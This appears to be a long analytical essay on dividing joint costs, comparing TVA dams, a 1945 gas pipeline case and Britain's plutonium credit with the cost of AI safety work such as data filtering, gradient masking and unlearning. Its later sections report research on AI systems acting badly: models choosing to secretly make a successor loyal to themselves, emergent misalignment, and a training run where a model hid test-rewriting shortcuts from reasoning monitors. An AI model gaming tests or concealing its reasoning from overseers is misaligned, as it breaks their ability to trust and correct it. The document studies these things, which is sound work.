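Congress set up the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to develop the Tennessee River. Its dams had three main outputs: navigation, flood control and electric power. Much of the concrete served all three, so its cost was joint. The US Code's *Allocation and charge of value and cost of plants to particular objects* requires TVA's board to decide how much of the value or cost of certain early plants to charge to flood control, navigation, fertiliser, national defence and power.

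Customers paid for the electricity, while taxpayers paid for navigation and flood control. If TVA charged a dollar of common cost to navigation, it could leave that dollar out of the cost of power.

### How TVA divided the cost of its dams

TVA considered 13 methods, from equal shares to plain judgment, and chose one called "alternative justifiable expenditure". Its staff first added up the direct costs, meaning the cost of anything that served only one purpose, such as a lock for boats. They then estimated the cost of three imaginary systems, one providing the same navigation as the real dams, one the same flood control and one the same power. They checked that each system would be worth building, subtracted each purpose's direct costs from the estimate for its system, and divided the common cost roughly in proportion to what was left. The table gives the results for 16 dams at 30 June 1945,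 in millions of dollars.

| | Navigation | Flood control | Power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a single-purpose system | 225.5 | 227.7 | 374.9 | 828.2 |
| Direct cost of the real dams | 41.3 | 47.3 | 128.6 | 217.1 |
| Remainder | 184.3 | 180.4 | 246.3 | 611.0 |
| Share of common cost | 30% | 30% | 40% | 100% |
| Common cost assigned | 103.7 | 103.7 | 138.3 | 345.6 |
| Direct and common cost | 145.0 | 151.0 | 266.9 | 562.8 |

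Power bore 47 per cent of the total cost. Its share would have been 23 per cent if TVA had charged it only its direct cost, and 84 per cent if TVA had added all the common cost. TVA described every method as informed judgment and did not claim that its own formula was scientific.

*Allocation of the Tennessee Valley Authority Projects* (1943), an engineering paper on TVA's first three dams, shows that a large change in the division of common costs has a much smaller effect on each purpose's share of the total, because the direct costs don't change. On the 1945 figures, moving another 10 per cent of the common cost to power would have raised power's share of the total by only 6 percentage points. But that would still have added $35 million, or 13 per cent, to the cost assigned to power, which is a large difference for anyone selling electricity in competition with TVA.

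The estimates of benefits were less reliable than the arithmetic. In 1926 the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds and runs federal waterways, predicted that shippers on the river would save $22.8 million a year by 1940. TVA later surveyed 3,700 prospective shippers and estimated savings of $3.5 million. In 1948 the Corps estimated $8.1 million once traffic had matured. The imaginary navigation system would have cost between about $6.7 million and $8.2 million a year. It would not have been worth building if shippers saved only $3.5 million, and a strict use of the method would then have moved some of navigation's $104 million to the other purposes.

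### The private utilities' objection

These figures mattered to private power companies because President Roosevelt had promoted TVA's prices as a yardstick for judging theirs. The companies argued that the yardstick was false if taxpayers were paying for part of the power. They also challenged TVA in court. According to Financial History (2022), a three-judge court ruled in 1938 that TVA's work on the river was mainly for navigation and flood control, and did not aim to destroy any private company's business. The Supreme Court rejected the companies' appeal in 1939, holding that they had no legal right to be free of TVA's competition.

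The lower court ruled on what the dams were for, not on what percentage of the cost belonged to power. The companies' complaint about subsidy was reasonable, since no fact could show that 40 per cent was the right share. The best reply came a decade later, when the chairman of the Federal Power Commission calculated that, at the rates TVA was then charging, power revenue could repay the entire investment in TVA with interest within 50 years. If that forecast was right, electricity customers could have paid the whole cost, however TVA divided it.

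Flood control is a safety output, but the protection it gave did not depend on its share of the cost. A reservoir can hold back a flood only if it has empty space when the water arrives, whereas a full reservoir is better for generating power. TVA therefore kept space free, and at the start of the flood season 86 per cent of the controlled storage behind the 16 dams was available for floodwater. That space protected towns downstream, which would have been no safer if TVA's accountants had charged flood control 40 per cent of the common cost instead of 30.

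### Separable costs, remaining benefits

Other federal agencies also built dams, but they had no common approach to dividing the costs until the 1950s. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *EP 1165-2-1* records that the Army, the Interior Department and the Federal Power Commission agreed in 1954 to accept three methods: TVA's, division by use of the facilities, and a newer one called "separable costs, remaining benefits".

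1. Estimate the benefits of each purpose, and the cost of the cheapest separate project that would provide them.
2. Take the smaller of those two figures as the most that the purpose should pay.
3. Estimate the purpose's separable cost, which is the amount the builder would save by leaving that purpose out of the shared project.
4. Subtract the separable cost from the figure in step 2 to get the remaining benefit.
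5. Add up the separable costs and subtract them from the cost of the whole project. Divide what is left, the joint cost, in proportion to the remaining benefits.
6. Charge each purpose its separable cost plus its share of the joint cost.

SJAFCA, a flood control agency in California, uses a worksheet with much the same steps. The main change from TVA's method is in step 3. If a dam could be 10 metres lower without flood control, the money saved counts as a separable cost of flood control, even though the top 10 metres also store water for the turbines. TVA's direct costs would exclude that amount.

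Suppose a dam for irrigation, power and flood control costs $145 million. The figures in the table are in millions of dollars.

| | Irrigation | Power | Flood control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 100 | 50 | 20 | 170 |
| Cheapest separate project | 120 | 50 | 15 | 185 |
| Smaller of the two | 100 | 50 | 15 | 165 |
| Separable cost | 50 | 10 | 5 | 65 |
| Remaining benefit | 50 | 40 | 10 | 100 |
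| Share of the joint cost | 40 | 32 | 8 | 80 |
| Total charge | 90 | 42 | 13 | 145 |

These charges pass the incremental and stand-alone cost tests, and no purpose is charged more than its benefits are worth. The US Army Corps of Engineers teaches its planners the same limits. *The efficiency and equity of cost allocation methods for multipurpose water projects* (Loughlin, 1977) compared the three methods in the 1954 agreement and found that only this method met all three of the paper's tests of efficiency.

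It still depends on judgment, because an optimistic forecast can shift costs from one purpose to another. If the planners raise their estimate of irrigation's benefits from $100 million to $120 million without any change to the dam, irrigation's remaining benefit becomes $70 million and power's charge falls from $42 million to $36.7 million.

For an AI model, the same step would require deciding whose benefits to count. In the earlier example of a $106 million model, the method assigns $18 million of the cost to safety, the same as the Shapley value, if each output is worth more than its stand-alone cost. If safety is worth only $10 million, its share falls to about $9.4 million. A developer that counted its own sales might get the lower figure, while a government that counted harm to outsiders might get the higher one from the same formula and costs.

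### Regulated and unregulated gas

The US Supreme Court case *Colorado Interstate Gas Co. v. Federal Power Commission* (1945) tested how far courts would go in checking such a formula. It concerned a gas pipeline from the Texas Panhandle to Denver, which two companies ran as a single business. They sold gas within Texas, directly to factories in Colorado, and to local distributors for resale. The Commission could regulate only interstate sales for resale. Because all the customers shared the wells and much of the pipeline, the Commission had to decide how much of the cost to assign to those sales.

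The Commission sorted the costs into volumetric, capacity and distribution costs. It divided volumetric costs, including those of the wells, according to how much gas each customer took in 1939. It divided capacity costs, which included most of the cost of the pipeline, according to how much each took on 9 February, the busiest day of that year. It divided distribution costs, which were for the meters and regulating stations, according to the equipment each customer needed. The results, in thousands of dollars, were as follows.

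| Company | Sales | Revenue | Cost, including a fair return | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian River Gas | Regulated | 2,151 | 1,590 | 561 |
| Canadian River Gas | Unregulated | 242 | 188 | 54 |
| Colorado Interstate Gas | Regulated | 4,438 | 2,373 | 2,065 |
| Colorado Interstate Gas | Unregulated | 1,335 | 1,204 | 131 |

The Commission ordered the companies to cut their regulated rates by the full excess on regulated sales, $561,000 and $2,065,000 a year. It did not touch the excess on unregulated sales because it had no power over those rates. The companies therefore wanted more of the cost allocated to regulated sales. Moving $200,000 of Colorado Interstate's cost to regulated sales would have reduced the company's cut by $200,000.

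One of the company's objections shows how technical choices shifted costs between customers. The Commission had treated half of the return on the pipeline as a capacity cost and half as a volumetric cost. Colorado Interstate wanted all of it treated as a capacity cost, since factories might take less gas on the busiest day. Suppose distributors take 60 per cent of the gas over a year but 80 per cent on the busiest day. They would bear $800,000 of a $1 million return under the company's rule and $700,000 under the Commission's. The Court saw no reason why factories should pay less merely because they used less at the peak.

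Colorado Interstate also complained that its factory customers were paying for pipe north of Pueblo that their gas never passed through. The Court thought it fair to share the cost of the whole line because the Commission had found that nobody would have built it without both the factories at Pueblo and the distributors at Denver. Treating the stretch to Denver as a separate project would have implied that Denver was added to a Pueblo pipeline, when neither market had come first.

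Justice William Douglas wrote for the Court that allocation of costs "is not a matter for the slide-rule" and "has no claim to an exact science". The companies had wanted the Commission to split the physical property first, but Douglas replied that splitting the property was no more exact when the pipes and pumps worked as a single system. Congress had not prescribed a formula, so the courts would accept the Commission's formula unless it plainly conflicted with the law.

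Douglas's description is close to Thomas's later objection, but the Court drew the practical conclusion that a regulator that has to divide costs may pick a reasonable method and defend it. This worked in the gas case partly because the Commission already knew which sales it regulated. It could tell from contracts who bought the gas and whether they resold it, and from meters how much they took. AI developers have no comparable way to measure which of their work is safety work.

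### The plutonium credit

Britain's first large nuclear power station, Calder Hall, opened in 1956 and produced both electricity and plutonium for weapons. The Engineer's *November 1955* reproduces a report from the time that calls the electricity "a by-product in the production of plutonium". Patterson's *Going Critical* (1985), a critical history of British nuclear power, describes it the same way.

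The UK government reversed the labels when it announced a civil programme based on the same design. *A Programme of Nuclear Power* (1955) calls electricity the main product and plutonium the by-product. The reactors would still make both, but the new stations' owners would be in business to sell electricity.

The government then applied the by-product rule. It deducted the estimated value of the plutonium from the cost of running the stations and arrived at about 0.6 old pence per kilowatt-hour, about the same as the expected cost from new coal stations. It said nuclear electricity would cost "substantially more" without the plutonium credit.

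Plutonium had no market price, so officials had to choose one. A station could burn it in place of natural uranium, of which only one part in 140 can sustain a chain reaction, so plutonium was worth at least 140 times as much by weight. At most, it was worth as much as uranium 235, which enrichment plants separate at great expense. The government settled on "many thousands of pounds a kilogram" for the early years, and expected the value to fall once stations made more plutonium than new reactors needed, probably in 15 or 20 years.

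A hypothetical calculation shows how much depended on that choice. The white paper expected a ton of fuel to give 3,000 megawatt-days of heat. A station that turned 28 per cent of that into electricity would produce about 20 million units. In this example, the used fuel also contains 2 kilograms of plutonium, and the electricity costs 0.84d a unit before any credit. At £10,000 a kilogram, the plutonium is worth £20,000, or 4.8 million pence, which is 0.24d a unit.

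| Assumed value of plutonium per kilogram | Credit per unit of electricity | Stated cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 0.24d | 0.60d |
| £5,000 | 0.12d | 0.72d |
| Nothing | Nothing | 0.84d |
| −£2,000, if storing it costs more than it is worth | −0.02d × 2.4, or about −0.05d | 0.89d |

The real value of the plutonium credit also fell. In 1956 a minister told Parliament that 0.6d was still the best estimate (Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, 1956). Two years later a junior minister said the plutonium factor had "already fallen to such a low figure" that it mattered much less than before (Hansard, 1958). By 1964 the state electricity board assumed no credit for its new station at Wylfa, and its estimates for earlier stations had used substantially less than 0.1d a unit (Hansard, 1964). The minister at the time thought some credit might return if fast reactors, which can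 run on plutonium, made it more valuable.

Other buyers could still get some money for used fuel in the meantime. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported in *Nuclear Power Costs* (1961) that British suppliers had quoted $40 to $56 per kilogram of uranium for new fuel and a credit of $13 to $17 for the same fuel after use. The American government was paying $12 a gram for plutonium, a price guaranteed only until mid-1963. Governments and their agencies had set these prices and could change them.

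By the 1990s the by-product, plutonium, had become a liability. Hansard (1997) reports that Magnox Electric, which then owned the old stations, had set aside about £200 million to store its plutonium for 100 years and retrieve it afterwards. Plutonium still had no official price. A minister explained in Hansard (1991) that each owner chose a value for its plutonium and justified it to its auditors.

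The plutonium credit made the first programme look competitive with coal, but it was not the only influence on what followed. The white paper said that the decision to go ahead did not rest on precise cost comparisons, and cited the shortage of coal. After the Suez crisis threatened Britain's oil supply in 1956, the government raised its target from at most 2,000 megawatts to 6,000 megawatts by 1965. In 1960 it cut the target to 5,000 megawatts by 1968. Patterson attributes the cut to cheaper oil, more plentiful coal and better conventional stations. The credit did make the early estimates hard to judge, because anyone comparing nuclear power with coal first had to guess the future price of plutonium.

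The accounts became even less clear in 1958, when the government decided to modify some civil nuclear stations so that they could supply plutonium for weapons if needed. The modifications were mainly to let operators remove the fuel sooner, before too much of the plutonium 239 that bombs need had turned into plutonium 240. Arthur Palmer, a Labour MP, objected that nobody would then know the true cost of the electricity. The minister replied that the Atomic Energy Authority would adjust the price it paid for used fuel so that the electricity board lost nothing. This protected the board's finances but made the reported cost of electricity depend on a price agreed between two public bodies.

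### Safeguards by weight

None of these prices measured what plutonium could do in a bomb. The IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody has diverted material to weapons, measures that potential in kilograms. It plans its inspections around a "significant quantity". The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* quotes the definition from the agency's 2022 glossary: the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, including an allowance for processing losses.

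In the invented calculation, 4 tons of used fuel would contain one significant quantity of plutonium, whether an accountant valued it at £80,000, at nothing or at −£16,000. The British government expected its early stations to produce several hundred kilograms a year from 1964. At 400 kilograms, that is 50 significant quantities a year. By 1964, the electricity board had dropped the credit for plutonium from its estimates for new stations.

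The 8-kilogram figure is itself a convention. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed numerical goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the IAEA accepted them as such. These goals came two decades after the first British programme.

Safeguards coverage also depends on politics. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that Britain, the United States, Russia, China and France have voluntary agreements that apply to selected facilities. Inspectors use weight to determine how much material to look for, but governments still decide where they may look, even though a kilogram of plutonium in a British military store is as dangerous as one in an inspected plant.

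### Where AI differs

These cases support a fairly narrow role for cost allocation. It affected the price of TVA's electricity, the size of the gas companies' rate cut and the apparent cost of nuclear power. An AI law that taxed, subsidised or exempted part of a training budget would create similar disputes, and a regulator could probably settle them by choosing a method and applying it consistently. But dividing the costs would not show how dangerous a model was, just as it did not give TVA the empty storage it needed to stop floods and does not show the IAEA where the plutonium is.

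AI regulators lack a comparable physical measure. Two 4-kilogram lots of plutonium make 8 kilograms whoever weighs them, but skill at breaking into computers has no agreed unit. A model that scores 80 per cent on a hacking test isn't twice as dangerous as one that scores 40 per cent, and both scores may rise if the tester gives the model better tools or more time. Regulators also can't add a model's hacking skill to its knowledge of poisons to get a total.

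Safeguards also rely on the amount of plutonium staying the same unless someone adds or removes some. If a thief takes 8 kilograms from a store, an inspector can find the shortage by comparing the stock with the records. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original behind, so a check of the developer's stock would find nothing missing. The number of copies matters for security, but it doesn't measure the danger either, since one copy on the open internet can soon become thousands.

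An engineer can measure the heat a reactor has produced and use physics to estimate how much plutonium is in the fuel. Regulators can count the computing operations used to train a model, but nobody has an equally reliable way to estimate its hacking skill from that count. Governments could agree on a standard test and a pass mark, as the IAEA's advisers agreed on 8 kilograms of plutonium, but they would have to keep revising the test as people found new ways to use the models.

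## Whether training can separate safety from capability

If an AI developer could remove a dangerous skill from a model, or add honesty, without changing anything else, the outputs of training would have a split-off point. The developer would need no formula to find the cost of work done after that point. Reprocessing used reactor fuel allows this kind of separation. The fuel contains plutonium mixed with uranium and waste, and a reprocessing plant can dissolve it and take the plutonium out. The owner can then store the materials separately and record the costs of each.

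Researchers have looked before, during and after training for a point where safety can be separated from capability. A developer can't prove that such a point has been found just by itemising the cost of the safety work. It also has to know how much the method changed both the safety property and general ability, and how much extra computing it took.

### Filtering text before training

The earliest step a developer can take to separate safety from capability is to remove text on dangerous subjects from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, using unfiltered text for one model and filtered versions for the others.

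The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for words on a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents contain too few of these words to raise concern and go straight into the training set. A small language model, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then scores the rest, and the filter removes those scored as hazardous. The strictest version skips the second stage and discards every document the word list catches, which was 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents.

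The researchers used WMDP-Bio to measure what the models had learned. It is a public test of facts that are harmless in themselves but tend to go with dangerous expertise. A model can score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model cannot compare the choices. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version and worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice one. Their scores on common-sense reasoning, reading and other subjects did not decline overall.

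O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the second stage of the filter used 0.83 per cent as much compute as training the model. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. With 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, training took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, so the second stage took about 1.9 × 10^20. One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed would take about a week to do that many.

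Filtering looks more demanding when measured in chip-hours than in operations. The whole filtering run occupied 80 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips for a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours. *Alignment Pretraining*, which trained models of the same size on about the same amount of text, puts a full training run at roughly 20,000 chip-hours. On that basis, filtering used about 14 per cent as many chip-hours as training. The share is probably higher in chip-hours because the word search runs on ordinary processors and a small classifier makes poor use of a large chip. A cloud company would bill for the chip-hours, although a legal compute threshold would count only the operations.

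A developer can spread the cost of filtering over several models. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI reused earlier work to filter hazardous biology out of the training data for an open-weight model. The filter's cost then becomes a joint cost of all the models that use it. Filtering also takes less compute relative to training as models grow, because training compute rises with the number of parameters and filtering compute doesn't. For a model 100 times larger trained on the same text, filtering would take 0.0083 per cent as much compute as training, down from 0.83 per cent.

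That calculation assumes the same filter is good enough for the larger model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the number of harmful documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. A developer with a larger collection of text would therefore need a more accurate filter. Accuracy is already a problem, since the paper reports that a filter from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 per cent of the hazardous documents but that only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous.

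Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. Accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the share of measured knowledge that the filter removed was

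(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9/8.7, or about a third.

Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly, and the results for mathematics were noisy. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized and give no figure for the extra compute.

This result is weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, but the model's score had less room to fall. It was less than nine points above guessing, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model until it reached 50 per cent on the standard biology test. Chen and colleagues could also have removed more by lowering the score at which their filter rejected a document. The main drawback was worse performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

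They had trouble choosing a filter. A large model working from written instructions did best on artificial test documents, but it was too expensive to run on the whole collection. When they used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the trained model had slightly more knowledge of the hazardous subjects than it would have had with no filter. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial ones. A developer may therefore have to pretrain a model to find out whether a filter works, and those trial runs could cost much more than running the filter.

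Neither study assigns a cost to the text it removed. Chen and colleagues replaced it with text from a larger pool, and O'Brien and colleagues trained on some of the remaining text more than once. A developer that had already used all the good text it could find would have to repeat more of it or train on less.

Filtering does let a developer put hazardous documents somewhere else, as a refiner can with a residue. A filtered model can still use a hazardous document that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues treat this as a weakness in models that anyone can download, but suggest that a company selling access could benefit from it. Trusted researchers would get a model connected to a library of the removed documents, and everyone else would get the same model without the library. The library would be a separate product with its own costs and price.

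The separation may not last. O'Brien worries in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that companies see filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models, and expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve. A model that has learned ordinary biology well enough may be able to work out some of what the filter removed.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

A second group of methods keeps the hazardous text in the training data and controls where the model stores what it learns from it. Training adjusts the model's parameters using the gradient, which lists how much a small change in each parameter would change the model's error. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, modifies the gradient so that text on a chosen subject mainly changes a chosen set of parameters.

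Shilov and colleagues tested a newer version called selective gradient masking. It works as follows.

1. The developer reserves a small share of the parameters in every layer for the hazardous subject.
2. A classifier sorts the training text into hazardous documents, confidently harmless documents and everything else.
3. When the model reads a hazardous document, all its parameters take part in the prediction, but the program sets the gradient to zero for the ordinary ones. Only the reserved parameters change.
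4. When the model reads a confidently harmless document, the program switches the reserved parameters off, so the ordinary ones learn to work without them.
5. On all other text, the program trains the whole model in the usual way.
6. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which removes what they had learned.

Let F be the reserved parameters, R the ordinary ones, L the penalty and η the size of each adjustment. Training on a hazardous document changes F to F − η ∂L/∂F and leaves R unchanged. The 2024 method blocks the gradient earlier, as it passes back through the network, which disturbs the adjustments to other parameters and still lets some of the hazardous material into R.

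The fifth step could still teach the model some hazardous material, because the unsorted text will include some hazardous documents. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a model of 64 million parameters trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish standing in for the hazardous subject. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved parameters, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model would if trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same documents would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

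This seems to happen because, once the reserved parameters hold most of the model's Spanish, an unlabelled Spanish story mainly changes those parameters too. The leak also shrank as the researchers increased the model from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging for larger models but covers a very small range.

Their second experiment used a model with 254 million parameters and 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They tried to remove knowledge of biology, a subject that made up 3.7 per cent of the text. They compared masking with a weak filter, which dropped the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. The masked model was worse at predicting biology articles than either filtered model, so masking had removed more knowledge of biology. The masked model also kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the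 strictly filtered model did.

The paper reports a loss of general ability equivalent to wasting 5 or 6 per cent of the training compute (it gives both figures). The loss relative to using a good filter can be considerably larger. In the Spanish experiment, the masked model's English was only about as good as the English that a model with a 99 per cent accurate filter had reached four-fifths of the way through its training.

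On Wikipedia, the filtered models did slightly better on general subjects than the unfiltered model, because the same compute went to fewer subjects. A developer that left biology out of its definition of capability would record a gain, while one that sold its model to biologists would record a loss from the same training run. The size of the safety tax therefore depends partly on which abilities the developer counts.

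These models are thousands of times smaller than frontier models, and the researchers measured errors in predicting text instead of testing what the models could help someone do. The method is still relevant to cost accounting because one run yields two models. The last step removes the hazardous knowledge, and the developer could offer the model from before that step to vetted researchers. Anthropic already sells two versions of one underlying model, though Sacra says they differ in their safeguards.

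Suppose an ordinary run costs $100 million and the 6 per cent penalty holds at that scale. A developer that wanted both versions could get them from one masked run for about $106 million. Filtering would require two runs, for about $200 million. The developer could instead train the filtered model on the hazardous text afterwards, but Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that such late training may not teach the subject as well.

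Masking creates a split-off point only at the very end, so the whole $106 million is a joint cost of the two versions. Only later costs, such as vetting the people who use the hazardous version, belong to one version. The $6 million is the incremental cost of making the knowledge removable.

AE Studio's *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic* announces a joint paper, selected by a major machine-learning conference in 2026, on a method called GRAM. The firm says "you can't teach a model biology without brushing up against virology". This is true of the text, since a medical article may contain both. But the Wikipedia experiment suggests that the two can overlap less inside the model, because the masked model learned from articles on medicine and chemistry while picking up less of the biology in them.

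### Adding text about how AI systems behave

Filtering and masking change what a model knows, whereas *Alignment Pretraining* tried to change how a model tends to act by changing the text about AI in its training data. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material. They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, each with a choice of two actions. In one scenario, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the system's own goals.

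An ordinary model chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time in scenarios based on articles about AI safety. Other models were trained on text that was about 1 per cent artificial documents describing AI systems in similar situations.

| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios from articles | Bad choices, scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
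| Added documents in which AI systems act badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents in which AI systems act well | 9% | 6% |

The researchers wrote no documents matching the textbook scenarios, so the fall from 40 to 6 per cent shows that the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. All the models then went through the same fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made the bad choice 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI.

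Surprisingly, after fine-tuning, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also behaved better than the ordinary one. The paper suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later. If so, a disposition doesn't depend on the amount of text about it the way knowledge of Spanish does, and a developer can't remove it by removing the text.

The effect on general ability was small but uneven across tests. Average scores on seven tests fell from 49 to 45 per cent when the researchers added the good documents throughout training, and to 47 per cent when they added them only near the end. The paper calls this a minimal safety tax, but some scores fell further. Adding the documents throughout cut the score on a test of physical common sense from 66 to 55 per cent, where random guessing would score 50, and adding them late cut the score on a broad knowledge test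 from 53 to 47. Some of these changes may be chance, because the researchers couldn't afford to train each model several times.

The late version needed very little extra compute. It added 1 billion tokens to the 550 billion the model had already seen, an increase of less than 0.2 per cent. After fine-tuning, that model made the bad choice 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model that had seen the good documents from the start. Half of the added tokens repeated ordinary training text, so part of the extra compute went to preserving capability. The developer would also have to pay for writing the documents. Other AI models wrote about 11 billion tokens for the study, including the stories of bad behaviour.

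Choosing between two written actions is very different from what an AI agent does over a day of work with real tools. The study also left out reinforcement learning, which can change a model's behavior again.

### Fine-tuning and unlearning

Safety work on a finished model, such as the refusal training in *Beyond Task Completion*, is the easiest kind to price. But a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still be capable of explaining it.

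Unlearning goes further and tries to remove the knowledge itself. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which trains small sets of extra parameters at several layers of a finished model. The training aims to keep the model's internal activity the same on harmless text, but to push it into a pattern unrelated to the original on hazardous text, so that later layers can't use it.

On tests of hazardous knowledge, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering, and its effect on general ability was similarly small. It did better than filtering when the model was given a document containing the answer, because it also stopped the model from using the document. It doesn't require a new pretraining run, so a developer that has already spent $100 million on a model can still afford it. O'Brien and colleagues got the best overall results by combining the two methods.

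Safeguards that developers add late can be fragile. *Deep Ignorance* and *Beyond Data Filtering* both found that changes made during pretraining resisted tampering better.

Spending on safety can also fail to make a model safer. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filter by adding false statements about hazardous biology near the end of pretraining, hoping the model would learn the errors instead of the facts. The extra documents gave no clear improvement and often raised the model's score on the hazardous questions. Because the work had a clear safety purpose and a separate cost, it would have qualified for an exemption based on purpose alone. An auditor would have had to test the model to find out that the added documents hadn't clearly helped.

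These results make it difficult to account for safety separately. Work on a finished model has the most easily identified cost, but it separates safety from capability the least. Filtering data before pretraining separates them more deeply, but the developer gets that benefit only by paying for a full training run that also produces the model's capabilities.

### Narrow training with broad effects

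Other experiments show that training for one purpose can change other behaviour. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on computer code that contained security flaws, and the models' behaviour also became worse on subjects unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Alignment Pretraining* reports that later work has found the same effect in realistic training. It also reports that a model that had read about well-behaved AI did not resist the effect. One of the better defences so far is inoculation prompting, in which the developer labels the bad behaviour in the training examples. The label seems to stop the model from carrying the behaviour over to other situations. The same flawed code can therefore do more or less damage to a model's general conduct depending on a few words in the training example.

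Capability spending can affect a model's safety without appearing in the safety budget. Suppose a developer buys 100,000 programming examples for $2 million, and 5 per cent of them contain security flaws that nobody noticed. The purchase is capability spending, but training on the examples may make the model less honest. If the developer pays another $100,000 to have the examples checked, the model will write better code and may also behave better outside programming. A rule that exempts only work done solely to reduce risk would not cover this check, even though it might improve safety more than some exempt work.

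In October 2026, Google described the opposite case, in which a penalty for bad behaviour had an unwanted effect on safety. In reinforcement learning, a model may take a shortcut to a high score, such as rewriting the tests for its own code. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to catch such shortcuts. In one training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning as well.

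Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the change.

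A rough calculation shows how misleading the written reasoning had become. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in some period at the start of training, and that this number grew in proportion to the signs of shortcuts in its solutions.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

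The total number of shortcuts rose by 26 per cent and the number of hidden ones roughly quadrupled, but a count of only those mentioned in the model's output would show a fall of about 10 per cent.

The run was small and was not used for any model that Google sells, so the exact percentages may not hold for other models.

The Google case also makes it harder to treat safety as a single output. The penalty was meant to improve the model's conduct, but it left the developer knowing less about that conduct. Good conduct and knowledge of conduct both matter to safety, and they can trade off against each other as well as against capability. A developer in this position would have to find other ways to detect shortcuts and would record the expense under testing, with nothing linking it to the penalty that caused it.

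### Knowledge, refusals and dispositions

Whether training has a split-off point depends on what the developer wants to split off. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts, such as the steps of a laboratory technique, come from a small number of documents, so a model trained without those documents mostly won't know those facts. But a tendency to be rude, to deceive or to go along with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise facts, they suggest, so a model can learn it from almost anything people write.

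Two groups filtered toxic and generally harmful text out of training data, with disappointing results. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to lead into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. The groups suggested that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. The results of *Alignment Pretraining* fit this explanation, since adding examples of good conduct worked much better than removing discussion of AI.

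| What the developer wants to separate | Where it can act | Extra compute | What still changes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific knowledge | Training text, or reserved parameters | 0.83% for a filter, 5 to 6% for masking | Neighbouring subjects |
| Refusals | Fine-tuning examples | Part of the 1% or so that fine-tuning usually takes | Sometimes the ability to do ordinary tasks |
| General dispositions | Text about conduct, fine-tuning and the design of rewards | Under 0.2% for late documents, about 1% for documents throughout | General ability, and the disposition also responds to training for other purposes |

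Removing specific knowledge comes closest to having a separate cost. A developer can name the subject, remove the text, measure what the model no longer knows and report what the work cost. Losing neighbouring subjects will matter little to some customers and a lot to others. An accountant could reasonably treat the filtering like the removal of sulphur from diesel, except that it comes before the main process, not after.

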